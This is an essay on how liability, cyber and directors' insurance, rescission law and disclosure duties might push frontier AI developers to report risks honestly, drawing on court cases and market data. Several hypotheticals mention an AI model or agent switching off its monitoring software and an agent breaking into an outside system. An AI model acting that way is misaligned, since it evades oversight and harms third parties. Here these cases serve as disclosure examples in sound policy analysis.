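| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Excluded | Outside this type of cover anyway |

A company whose main product is a generative model would lose most of the coverage it wanted by accepting one of these clauses. The loss would be small for a business such as a bakery that takes orders through a chatbot, since most of its claims will come from customers slipping on wet floors or eating spoiled food.

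General liability insurance probably wouldn't cover the hospital records in the earlier examples even without these clauses, because standard American policies don't treat electronic data as property. The developer would claim on its professional liability (E&O) policy instead. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were becoming more common in those policies too.

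The number of policies that contain an exclusion is harder to establish. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO clauses, and that she expected insurers to start using them soon. An insurer with permission may still not use the clauses, or may use them only for some customers. Insurers of large and unusual risks can also often write their own wording without asking a regulator, so these requests are weak evidence of what a frontier developer's policy contains.

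In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A developer with such a policy does have something to lose, but less than the policy's limit suggests. The reckless developer from the break-even test saved $9 million in premium by understating its 4% chance of a $300 million loss. If the wording is so unclear that even an honest developer has only a 50% chance of being paid, a voided policy costs the reckless developer $150 million per accident on average, or $6 million a year. Lying would then be profitable even if the insurer caught every lie, unless the insurer had also cut its premiums to reflect the doubt.

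### When a developer insures itself

A developer that can't buy enough cover can self-insure by setting aside its own money for claims. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI considered doing this with investors' money and discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. According to PYMNTS, large companies often use captives to manage specialised risks internally.

The developer would set up a licensed subsidiary, called a captive, and pay it a premium each year. The captive would pay claims from the money that built up. A regulator would check that the captive had enough money to meet its obligations, but would have little reason to ask about jailbreaks.

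A developer might legally owe its captive the same duty of disclosure as it would owe any other insurer. But the developer owns the captive, and its own staff probably supply the captive's information, so there is no outsider to mislead. The developer also has no money to gain by being honest, because if the captive refused a $200 million claim over a disclosure failure, the captive's gain would offset its parent's loss.

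Self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the developer pays for its own accidents, but the developer has no reason to tell anyone else how likely those accidents are.

If the captive buys reinsurance, an outside company again bears some of the risk, and the captive has to describe that risk to it truthfully, as Pan Atlantic had to when it bought reinsurance from Pine Top. Suppose the captive pays the first $200 million of any loss and reinsurers pay the next $300 million. If the captive reports three incidents when there were seven, the reinsurers may be able to void their part of the cover. The developer would lose money from this only if an accident caused more than $200 million in losses. After a $400 million accident, for example, the developer and its captive would have to find another $200 million between them.

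A developer may also need to show its customers a policy from an established insurer. The insurer can issue the policy and pass most of the risk to the captive, an arrangement known as fronting. The insurer still has to pay if the captive can't, so it will look closely at the captive's finances, but perhaps less closely at the developer's models.

### Cover compared with wealth

OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors when the reports about its insurance appeared, and its cover of at most $300 million was about 0.5% of that. If a lawsuit cost it $3 billion, it would have to pay at least $2.7 billion itself with the insurance and the full $3 billion without it. OpenAI would rather keep the cover, but losing it would be unlikely to determine whether the company survived.

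Anthropic has even less to fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so the whole copyright settlement came to little more than 1% of its cash. Its share sale the following month raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although the prospectus provided for some of the shares to come from existing shareholders, who would keep the proceeds. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, but a few hundred million dollars of insurance would still make little difference to it. Google and Meta are probably in a similar position, since they could also pay a claim of that size themselves.

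A small policy can still make it unprofitable to lie to the insurer, because in the break-even test the premium saved shrinks along with the cover. But a rich developer may have much larger reasons to keep a fact secret. If the insurer caught every lie, telling the truth would be worth an average of $3 million a year to the reckless developer. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $15 billion. If sending a bad test result to the insurer added even a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of a leak that caused such a fall, the expected loss would cancel the whole $3 million. Insurers can sign confidentiality agreements, and a listed company may have to tell shareholders about a serious problem anyway. But an executive is likely to worry more about a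 possible leak than about a higher premium.

Investors are probably a bigger threat to a dishonest listed developer than its liability insurer. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood, and can in principle recover up to the offering price. For Anthropic's offering, the theoretical maximum is $81.3 billion, about 270 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

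Directors can be personally liable in such a lawsuit, and directors' and officers' insurance pays for claims like this. Anthropic told investors that this insurance was getting more expensive. A company with $131 billion can manage without a policy, but an uninsured director could lose their house and savings. This may be the only policy that a senior person at a frontier developer would fear losing, although that fear would mainly encourage honesty about the facts that directors' insurers ask about.

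### Smaller companies and specialist insurers

By contrast, medical clinics may refuse to sign a contract with a start-up that sells an AI receptionist until it shows them a certificate of insurance. If its insurer voids the policy, the start-up has to pay any claim itself and may also lose those customers. Insurers often ask applicants whether another insurer has ever cancelled or refused their cover, so replacing the policy could be difficult.

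The threat of losing a policy can be much stronger if customers would leave too. Suppose the start-up has $4 million of assets and a 4% chance each year of a $1 million claim, but tells its insurer that the chance is 1%, saving $30,000 in premium. If it could lose only the policy, the insurer would have to catch 75% of lies to make lying unprofitable, as in the earlier example. If it would also lose $2 million in profits from departing customers, catching just over 25% would be enough. However, an insurer has less reason to investigate a $1 million claim than a $300 million one.

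Specialist insurers can reduce that problem by checking before they sell. The start-up Armilla, for example, examines models before insuring them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. For several years, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. Testudo concentrates on businesses that might be sued over their use of generative AI.

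These insurers' customers have more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to answer truthfully, but they know much less about frontier models. The start-up can report how often its AI receptionist books the wrong appointment, but it can't disclose that the underlying model switched off its monitoring software in a private test the developer never told it about.

### If the market grows

Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the United States can build a robust market for AI insurance, and that such a market would speed up the adoption of AI. The paper, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published in September, proposes four policy interventions to build that market. Allen is concerned that businesses will be slower to use AI if they can't insure it, so these proposals would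 probably help AI users and smaller vendors before they gave frontier developers much larger coverage limits.

Policy limits would have to be many times higher before the largest developers had much to fear from losing their cover. Anthropic would need a policy of about $13 billion, more than 40 times OpenAI's reported maximum, for its loss to cost the company a tenth of the cash it held in October. Insurers are unlikely to offer that much soon if Kalinich is right about their capacity. Compulsory cover, or a mutual insurer owned by the developers, might raise limits further than the ordinary market would.

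Growth among smaller companies could still put some indirect pressure on developers. An insurer with 500 customers that all rely on the same model could lose money on all of them from a single fault, so it has a strong reason to ask how the developer tested the model. It could charge more or refuse cover when a vendor can't supply the test results. A developer that wants to sell to those vendors would have a commercial reason to provide those results.

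But the developer would not be the policyholder, so it would have no cover to lose if the results were false. Under English law, a vendor that passed the results on in good faith could have its own claim reduced, and would then have to sue the developer to recover the difference.

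## What happened when insurers relied on companies' answers about cyber security?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data theft, ransoms and fraudulent transfers. It is the closest existing test of how disclosure might work for AI developers, because the risk is technical and changes quickly, and the buyer usually describes its own defences on a form. Two American insurers went to court over answers on such forms, but neither case produced a ruling on whether the answers were false.

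### Travelers v International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. In such an attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. When ICS applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in early 2022, it disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

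Travelers asked ICS about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* quotes the questions. On the application, Travelers asked whether ICS required MFA "for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes. In a separate statement, called an attestation, ICS also answered yes about MFA for internal and remote administrator access to its "endpoints/servers". The company's president signed both documents.

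The policy, with a limit of $1 million, began on 4 April 2022, and in May ransomware attackers got into one of ICS's servers. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022) summarises the complaint that Travelers filed on 6 July. While investigating the attack, Travelers had learned that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy had it known this, and asked the federal court to rescind it.

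Seven weeks later, the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that ICS gave up cover for all "past, present, and future claims" and that each side paid its own legal costs. ICS therefore lost its ransomware claim and its cover for the seven months left on the policy.

Taft, a law firm, thinks ICS could have contested the insurer's case. The question on the application didn't mention servers. The attestation did, but Taft suggests that a password plus a badge for the server room might count as MFA. That seems doubtful, because the question also covered remote access. Taft's best point is that the signature blocks certified the answers only to the signer's knowledge and belief. Illinois law normally lets an insurer void a policy over a misstatement that materially affected the risk, even if the applicant didn't intend to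 deceive. But under a 2003 Illinois decision, an insurer that asks only for the signer's belief has to prove that the signer knew the answer was false.

An AI developer's insurer could have the same problem. Suppose the form asks whether the developer monitors its agents, and the developer monitors the agents its customers use but not those its engineers use. The chief executive, who doesn't know about the gap, answers yes "to the best of my knowledge". An insurer that wants a dependable answer should ask about each group of agents separately and leave that phrase out of the form.

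### Columbia Casualty v Cottage Health

Cottage Health System runs hospitals in and around Santa Barbara, California. Its one-year policy from Columbia Casualty, part of the insurer CNA, began on 1 October 2013 and covered privacy claims up to $10 million. Patients later alleged in a lawsuit that the medical records of about 32,500 people were publicly accessible online from 8 October to 2 December. Columbia believes that a server's settings let anyone in without a password, which allowed Google's search engine to find the files.

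Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit, more than $168,000 to defend it, and more than $860,000 for lawyers, forensic experts and notices to patients. It reserved the right to recover the money and then sued Cottage for it.

When Cottage applied for its policy with Columbia Casualty, it filled in a "Risk Control Self Assessment" and answered yes to every question that the insurer later disputed. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) sets out what the insurer says it found.

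| What Cottage said it did | What Columbia says it found |
|---|---|
| Replaced factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system was first installed |
| Checked for security patches weekly and installed them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| Reassessed security threats at least yearly | Cottage had no regular risk assessments and reviewed its policies every three years |
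| Had a way to detect unauthorised access | Cottage had no vulnerability scanner |
| Required outside firms holding its data to have enough money or insurance to pay for a breach | An outside technology firm involved in the leak had neither |

These are one side's allegations, and some are stronger than others. A vulnerability scanner looks for weak points rather than intruders, so Cottage could have been able to detect unauthorised access even without one.

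Columbia could make its first argument even if every answer in the application was true. The policy excluded losses involving a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" described in the application. In effect, this made each answer a warranty for the whole year. The application also included a clause making it "the basis of the contract". England has since abolished such clauses for business insurance. The exclusion made an exception for an employee who carelessly bypassed a control. Under similar wording, an AI developer might keep its cover if an engineer switched off a monitor by mistake, but not if it had told the insurer it had a monitor that it never installed.

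If courts enforced such an exclusion literally, cyber insurance would be worth much less, since many successful attacks involve some lapse in security. Columbia sued in May 2015, but the judge dismissed the case in July because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the ruling left the exclusion's validity undecided. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016, also asking the court to rescind the policy and offering to return the premium.

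A federal judge then paused the second lawsuit because of a parallel case in state court (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). Columbia appealed and was still arguing against the pause in September 2017 (Mealey's, 2017, *Insurer Court Erred In Abdicating Its Duty To Exercise And Retain Jurisdiction*). There seems to be no public record of a later decision on Cottage's answers, or of whether Cottage repaid anything.

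### Did applicants become more careful?

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have published a judgment on whether a false answer about cyber security voids a policy. Related rulings concern other questions. In January 2026, for example, a Texas federal court ruled for Southwest Airlines in a dispute with a cyber insurer over which losses from a 2016 computer failure the policy covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026).

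An Illinois case is legally closer, although it did not involve cyber security. The court let an insurer, Berkley, rescind Call One's policy because the company had made material misrepresentations in a renewal application. According to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025), the court rejected Call One's argument that Berkley had given up the right to rescind by first fighting the claim on the policy's terms. Columbia, which asked for rescission only in its second lawsuit, might have benefited from similar reasoning.

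Insurers sometimes blame a customer's suppliers when a safeguard is missing. A Chubb company paid more than $500,000 after a 2024 ransomware attack on CoWorx, a staffing firm, and then sued two of CoWorx's suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports the allegation that one of them had never set up MFA, although its contract clearly required it. A company in CoWorx's position could have told an insurer that it had MFA and honestly believed it.

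*Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* (Lawton, 2022) suggested that the ICS case could change how underwriters judge what applicants say about themselves. The case may also have frightened some applicants into checking their answers before signing, though there is little evidence of this.

The available surveys measure spending. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their investment in cyber security to apply for insurance. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey of 1,132 IT professionals by the software company Kaseya. It found that compliance or insurance rules prompt security spending as often as attacks do, and that 36% of respondents consider MFA the security practice that causes the most friction. A company whose staff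 find MFA that annoying might well leave gaps in it and still tick yes on the insurance application.

So insurers can apparently get companies to buy better defences. Finding out whether the two lawsuits made anyone more truthful would require comparing companies' answers with independent inspections, both before and after July 2022, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Companies' answers alone can't show whether they exaggerated their security. According to Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, between 90% and 100% of organisations using an application tool from the insurance broker Marsh said by August 2025 that they had multi-factor authentication (MFA). Okta, which sells login software, put MFA use at about 70%. Some of Marsh's clients may have exaggerated, but the two companies counted different groups of customers, and those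 who apply for cyber insurance have an extra reason to install MFA.

### The case against questionnaires

An applicant can also answer truthfully and tell the insurer almost nothing. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and used text-message codes as the second proof of identity. An attacker captured the login details, took over the chief financial officer's account and sent fraudulent wire transfers that cost the company £150,000. The company could have truthfully answered yes to the usual MFA question, so the threat of rescission would not have pushed it to tell its insurer that it relied on text-message codes.

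In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on cases like this to argue that long questionnaires often fail to capture how a company has set up its safeguards, so insurers can't measure its risk well and base most premiums on revenue or industry instead. A company that improves its security therefore often gets no discount, and has less reason to bother. According to the paper, insurers could inspect their customers more closely, but brokers and clients press them to keep the process simple, and an insurer that insists on more may lose the business to a competitor.

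Figures from Marsh, reported by Reinsurance News, support the first step. Companies whose MFA resists phishing (tricking people into handing over their login details) were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than companies with other kinds of MFA. Each 25% increase in the share of computers running software that detects intruders was associated with a further 10% reduction. If a form asked only whether a company used this software, a company with it on 25% of its computers could answer yes, just like a company with it on all of them, even though by these figures the second would be over a quarter less likely to suffer a breach.

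But in an earlier study, Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched organisations' answers to hundreds of questions with their insurance claims and found that some answers did predict fewer incidents. Those patterns would probably have been much weaker if most applicants had made their answers up. The patterns are only correlations, and a well-run company may be better both at security and at filling in forms. Still, they suggest that detailed questions are worth asking.

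Schwarcz and Wolff's point about pricing is more damaging to the case for honest disclosure. As the break-even test showed, an applicant can gain from honesty only if its answers affect its premium. Insurers can avoid this problem by making a safeguard a condition of cover, as Travelers said it had done, but applicants without the safeguard then have more reason to lie.

### Trout's reply

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have started to overcome these problems. Besides using a yearly form, they now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on certain controls that customers must have, including MFA and software that detects intruders. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which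 sells insurance for AI, but says that the research predates the job and that the company did not fund it.

Scanning would probably have helped more in the Cottage lawsuit than in the ICS one. If Google could find Cottage's patient records, an insurer scanning the hospitals' public systems could have found the open server. The missing protection on ICS's server would have been much harder to see from outside. A cloud company could have reported it only if that company hosted the server or managed its logins.

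Insurers have not stopped using forms either. In an October 2026 paper, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was still urging them to ask better questions, such as which accounts need MFA and which methods the company allows. Hinton notes that Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, worked on the paper, so the paper's support for phishing-resistant MFA deserves somewhat less weight. In November, San Jose (2026) reported in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that attackers had moved on from the methods insurers ask about.

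Trout's second argument works even if insurers never learn to tell careful customers from careless ones. Premiums based on company size and how much a product is used still rise as a company does more. An AI developer whose agents were used twice as much would pay more, which might slow it down a little. That could make the industry safer, but it wouldn't make developers more honest about anything except their size.

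### What the loss figures can settle

Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that its loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, are under control. This shows that insurers can set adequate prices overall, but it is weaker evidence that they made anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff recall that an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $80 million has a loss ratio of 80%. If it doubles its premiums and still pays out $80 million, the ratio falls to 40%, even though its customers are as easy to hack as before.

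Recent claims show how quickly cyber risks change. Hinton reports that at one cyber insurer, Resilience, phishing, other forms of deception and transfer fraud made up 85.3% of losses in the first half of 2026, up from 17.7% two years earlier. A questionnaire designed around the ransomware of 2024 would have missed much of what caused losses in 2026.

The share of losses from deception and fraud could have risen because the controls insurers demanded failed, or because other losses fell. Suppose Resilience's losses in the earlier period were $100 million, of which $17.7 million came from deception and fraud. If that $17.7 million had stayed the same while all other losses shrank to about $3 million, the share would also have reached 85%, and insurers' demands for better security would look like a great success. Deciding between these explanations would require the number and cost of attacks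 per insured company, preferably alongside figures for similar companies without insurance.

The Geneva Association reports that average cyber insurance payouts cover close to 70% of what an incident costs a small or medium-sized company. Payouts that high would be unlikely if insurers routinely voided policies after attacks, although figures drawn from claims files may leave out some refused claims. This suggests that an applicant who lies may have a fairly low chance of losing cover.

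### Testing a model instead of asking about it

Trout argues that AI is in one way easier to insure than earlier technologies, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails (red-teaming). Nobody could do that to a nuclear reactor. In the earlier example, a developer says its model refuses 99% of requests for help with attacking hospitals. If the model is public, an insurer could send it 1,000 such requests through an ordinary paid account and count the refusals. If the model refused only 700, the insurer would know the claim was false before selling the policy. It could repeat the test after each update, much as cyber insurers rescan a network.

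Even this testing may need the developer's cooperation. The developer's terms of use might forbid it, and its security team might reasonably block an account that had just asked 1,000 times for help with attacking hospitals.

The insurer needs much more help to learn what a model can do without its safeguards. A public model that refuses to design a pathogen may still be able to design one, and only the developer can provide a version that doesn't refuse. An insurer also can't scan for a model used only inside the company, or for an incident recorded only in the developer's logs. These facts are more like the login settings on ICS's server than Cottage's open files. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer might know how much computing the developer used, but it probably wouldn't know that an agent had switched off its monitor.

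Required controls carry over less easily to AI. Cyber insurers at least agree on multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff say there is little agreement on which AI safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They add that even cyber insurers often lack good evidence about which controls are effective, partly because lawyers sometimes keep the details of an incident out of the record. Marsh could compare many companies' answers with their insurance claims. There are too few frontier developers for a similar comparison, though it might work for the thousands of businesses that use their models.

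Trout replies that insurers can price a risk without much loss history if they study it closely enough. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, and they were roughly right. But those insurers also inspect the plants they cover. An AI insurer would need similar access, such as the right to examine unreleased models and read incident logs.

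A developer has a legal reason to grant that access, at least in England, because an insurer that held the logs would find it harder to complain later that the developer hadn't disclosed an incident recorded in them. The developer might still prefer an insurer that only asks for a completed form, and its broker would probably know of one.

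## What stops insurers from voiding large companies' policies?

The most detailed count of voided policies seems to come from American health insurance, and it covers people who bought their own insurance rather than companies. Assurant, UnitedHealth and WellPoint told a congressional inquiry that they had rescinded 19,776 policies between 2003 and 2007, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding the Individual Health Insurance Market* (2009). The true number was higher, because UnitedHealth supplied nothing for the first two years and WellPoint left out some subsidiaries. Their reported savings total $299.2 million, or about $15,000 per policy, not counting the future medical bills they avoided.

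Nobody could easily turn that count into a rate. When congressional investigators asked the 50 state insurance regulators, only four could give the total number of rescissions in their state, and only ten knew how many individual policies were in force.

Small businesses can lose their cover in much the same way. Santiago (2026), in *Union Mutual voids two policies over wrong apartment count*, describes a July ruling by a New York appeals court. A property owner had told Union Mutual that a building had two apartments when it had three, and the insurer found out after someone sued the owner over an injury. Its guidelines showed it would have charged more for three apartments, and the court let it void both of the owner's policies. On the same reasoning, the developer in the hospital example would lose its whole $100 million claim in New York, because it paid $6 million for cover that should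 have cost $10 million.

There seem to be no published figures for large companies, but insurers do sometimes try to void their policies. In June 2026, Great American sued to rescind seven liability policies held by members of a Californian property group that allegedly controls more than 22,000 homes (Romero, 2026, *Great American sues to rescind seven policies tied to California landlord*). Two of the companies had stated that they obeyed all state landlord laws. Great American says these statements were false and wants them to count against the other companies too.

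Figures for rejected claims don't show how often insurers void large companies' policies. Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues (2022) found in *Trust and Insurance Contracts* that one multinational insurer rejected about 20% of homeowners' claims across 28 countries, but its reasons included limits on the cover and missing receipts. Insurers may void large companies' policies very rarely, or do it in private.

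### Checking the answers after a loss

The health insurers' methods explain much of the hostility to rescission. Some sold policies quickly and examined a customer's application closely only after an expensive claim, a practice critics call post-claims underwriting. WellPoint and Assurant automatically investigated every customer with certain conditions, including leukaemia and a twin pregnancy. WellPoint gave one manager a perfect performance score after rescissions under that manager saved $9.8 million in a year.

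Many of the mistakes they found were innocent. An insurance agent filling in a form over the phone apparently entered a Virginia man's weight as 215 pounds instead of 310. A WellPoint subsidiary rescinded his policy after he claimed for surgery, against a company lawyer's advice. Otto Raddatz, a restaurant owner with lymphoma, lost his cover shortly before a stem cell transplant because he had not mentioned possible gallstones and an aneurysm. His doctor had never told him about them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing transcript, *Termination of Individual Health Policies by Insurance Companies* (2012). His insurer reinstated him after the Illinois attorney general's office intervened.

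Material from the House Oversight Committee (2012) warns that small groups, as well as individuals, were likely to face post-claims underwriting if they made large claims in their first year or two. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Coverage rescissions draw congressional scrutiny* notes that some states had already made the practice illegal.

A Mississippi court explained the objection in 1994. If an insurer turns down an applicant at the start, the applicant can look for cover elsewhere. If it waits until the applicant is seriously ill, nobody else will sell them a policy. Waiting can also be profitable. Suppose an insurer sells policies for $1,000 each to 100 people it would have refused had it checked, and four of them make claims. It can refund those four instead of paying their claims, and keep the other $96,000.

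The insurers replied that they needed rescission to combat fraud, according to RTTNews' *Lawmakers Rail Against Individual Health Insurance System*. Greg Walden, the subcommittee's senior Republican, criticised them harshly but also said that some case files showed deliberate concealment, and that lies on applications raise costs for other customers. But when the chairman asked the three companies' executives to stop rescinding except for fraud, they all refused (American Medical News, 2009). Congress imposed roughly that limit on health insurers in 2010.

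Lawmakers suggested that insurers could vet applications when they arrived, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Revoke Plans To Avoid Paying For Patients With High Costs*. But honest applicants would have to help pay for this. The careful developer from the break-even example has a 1% chance of a $300 million loss, so its fair premium is $3 million. If a full investigation costs $3 million, investigating before every sale would double the price, while investigating only after a claim would add an average of $30,000.

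But a check before the sale needn't be that thorough. Reading the incident log and testing the model for a day would cost far less than a team of litigators, and several insurers could split the cost. A judge who had read the health insurance cases would have little sympathy for an insurer that asked two vague questions about AI before the sale and hired forensic experts only after a $100 million claim.

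### What an insurer risks by rescinding

Union Mutual won because it could prove what it would have done. The New York court wanted documents such as "underwriting manuals, bulletins, or rules pertaining to similar risks", and the insurer had guidelines that covered the number of apartments. Insurers have few such records for AI developers, and underwriters usually negotiate a large company's cover individually, so insurers would have to rely much more on the underwriters' testimony, which is easier to challenge.

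An insurer could also lose the right to rescind through waiver, by treating the policy as valid after learning the truth. In *Denied, voided, renewed* (Romero, 2026), a brokerage accuses its flood insurer of declaring its policy void, keeping the premiums, and then renewing the same policy a month later. If that is true, the renewal could count as a waiver.

Courts can be more patient than that example suggests. Cutter & Buck, a sportswear company in Washington State, had recorded shipments to three distributors as sales, although the distributors were only holding the goods until Cutter & Buck found real buyers. When the goods came back, the company hid the returns in its accounts. Its finance chief, Steve Lowber, knew this when he signed the application in August 2001 to renew its directors' and officers' insurance with Genesis.

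A year later, Cutter & Buck told Genesis about the shipments and said it would probably have to correct its accounts. Genesis proposed tripling the premium. On 12 August 2002 Cutter & Buck announced that the returns had been deliberately misrecorded, and two days later Genesis agreed to extend the cover, provided that it received further documents. Genesis then cashed the premium cheque and did not rescind until December.

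In *Cutter & Buck, Inc. v. Genesis Insurance* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found that Genesis had not waived its right to rescind. Because Washington law requires intent to deceive, Genesis did not know it had grounds to rescind until the announcement of 12 August. The court held that Genesis could then take time to confirm the facts, since pushing insurers to rescind before they had investigated would be unwise. Genesis obtained the key documents only in late October or early November, and rescinded soon afterwards. So a law that makes rescission harder can also give the insurer longer to decide.

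An insurer of a large company still has more chances to lose its right to void the policy by mistake. Its claims department might learn about a false answer in the same week that its underwriters collect a premium instalment or add a new subsidiary to the policy. The insurer can reduce this risk by telling its underwriters as soon as it reserves its rights.

An insurer that wrongly rescinds a policy may owe more than the claim. American policyholders can often sue for bad faith when an insurer unreasonably refuses to pay. A liability insurer that refuses to settle also risks owing more than the policy limit. Suppose the hospitals offer to accept the developer's $100 million policy limit. The insurer refuses because it believes the policy is void, and a jury then awards the hospitals $250 million. If the policy turns out to be valid, a California court could make the insurer pay all $250 million.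 Ignoring legal costs, refusing makes sense only if there is more than a 60% chance that the policy is void.

The insurer could instead pay the hospitals and then sue the developer for the money, as Columbia Casualty did with Cottage Health. This works best against a policyholder rich enough to repay the insurer. The danger is smaller in England, where insurers must pay valid claims within a reasonable time but do not break that rule just by disputing a claim on reasonable grounds.

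Ordinary customers can also sue for bad faith, and Walden told the 2009 hearing that the health insurers' recent settlements with medical providers and customers whose policies they had rescinded had topped tens of millions of dollars. A large company also has a broker whose other business the insurer wants. Suppose an insurer could save $20 million by voiding its share of a developer's cover, and makes $10 million a year from the broker's other clients. If the broker moved half of that business elsewhere, the lost income would cancel the saving within four years. The broker has its own reason to fight for the claim, because the developer may sue it if the insurer voids the policy over a badly prepared application. It is unclear how often brokers move business to punish insurers.

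Insurers may also have to wait until lawsuits against the company are over. To prove that the developer lied, its insurer may have to prove that the developer knew its agents were dangerous, which the hospitals also want to prove. Insurers faced a similar problem when they tried to rescind Bally Total Fitness's policies after it announced accounting errors. A federal court dismissed their case in 2006 because deciding it might harm Bally's defence against its shareholders, according to *Federal Court Declines to Decide Rescission Issues Until Underlying Shareholder Suits Resolved*. The insurers could try again once the shareholders' suits were over.

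By then both sides may prefer to settle. Many large policies, particularly in London and Bermuda, require private arbitration of disputes. Either way, the outcome usually stays confidential, so a developer that lost $50 million of cover over a false answer would not serve as a warning to others.

### Whose lie counts?

Large buyers can also negotiate to remove or limit the insurer's right to rescind. They mainly do this through a severability clause, which prevents one insured person's knowledge or lie from voiding the others' cover. This clause matters most in directors' and officers' insurance, because one policy may cover dozens of people who know very different things. Without it, an insurer that proves it relied on a material falsehood can usually rescind the policy for everybody, according to CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers.

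Executives demanded these clauses when insurers were competing hard for business, and insurers routinely agreed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Understanding D&O Severability Provisions* (2004). After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, directors' insurers tightened the market and increasingly looked for grounds to rescind policies (Reed Smith, 2017). Two court decisions from early 2004 show how much depended on the clauses' wording.

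HealthSouth was one of the world's largest providers of physical therapy. By 2004, eleven of its current and former officers and employees had pleaded guilty over a scheme to falsify its accounts. Its directors' insurance for 2001–02 totalled $200 million in 15 layers. Federal Insurance covered the first $10 million, and "excess" insurers covered the layers above, each paying only after losses had used up the layers below.

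In *In Re HealthSouth Corp. Ins. Litigation* (2004), the insurers said that the false accounts had misled them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama assumed that this was true and that none of them would have sold its policy if it had known, but still held that they could not rescind the cover of innocent directors and officers. Federal's policy treated the application as a separate application by each person, and provided that no person's knowledge "shall be imputed to any other Insured Person". An insurer could rescind only against someone who had personally made a statement they knew to be false, in the application or in another document that its policy specifically mentioned. Federal had not required a renewal application since 1994, so it had very little to rely on.

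The excess policies had no severability clause, but the court applied Federal's clause to them too, because they followed the terms of the policy beneath them unless they specifically provided otherwise. Leaving a clause out did not count as specifically providing otherwise. The judge also thought the insurers' reading would make the cover illusory, since directors buy it largely to protect themselves from other people's misstatements.

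HealthSouth itself had less protection. Under an amendment to the policy, every insured person's knowledge counted against the company when investors sued it over its shares. The insurers could still try to avoid covering those lawsuits if they proved that a relevant document contained a knowingly false statement. HealthSouth had the stronger protection only when it claimed back money it had spent on its directors' liabilities.

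Cutter & Buck's policy also had a severability clause, but with an exception for "material information known to the person or persons who signed the Application". Lowber had signed, so his knowledge counted against every director and officer. They all lost their cover, including Fran Conley, the outside director who had discovered the shipments after becoming interim chief executive. The company lost its cover too, because a separate part of the clause voided the entire policy if the application contained deliberate falsehoods.

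The company's broker had asked Genesis to "Provide Severability to the Application" without suggesting any wording, and did not ask for changes to the clause that Genesis's underwriter drafted. The appeal court upheld the result in *Cutter & Buck Inc. v. Genesis Insurance* (2005). A Californian court reached a similar decision about the internet company Homestore in 2006, according to Troutman's *California Insurance*, so developers based in California have particular reason to read the exception for signers.

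The clause can also list the officers whose knowledge counts against the company. For certain questions, the application in *Clearone Communications, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance* limited these officers to the chairman, president, chief executive, chief operating officer, chief financial officer and general counsel. If a developer's head of safety knew that an agent had broken into an outside system, but none of those six officers did, that knowledge would not count against the company under ClearOne's wording. It would count under HealthSouth's if the head of safety was an insured person.

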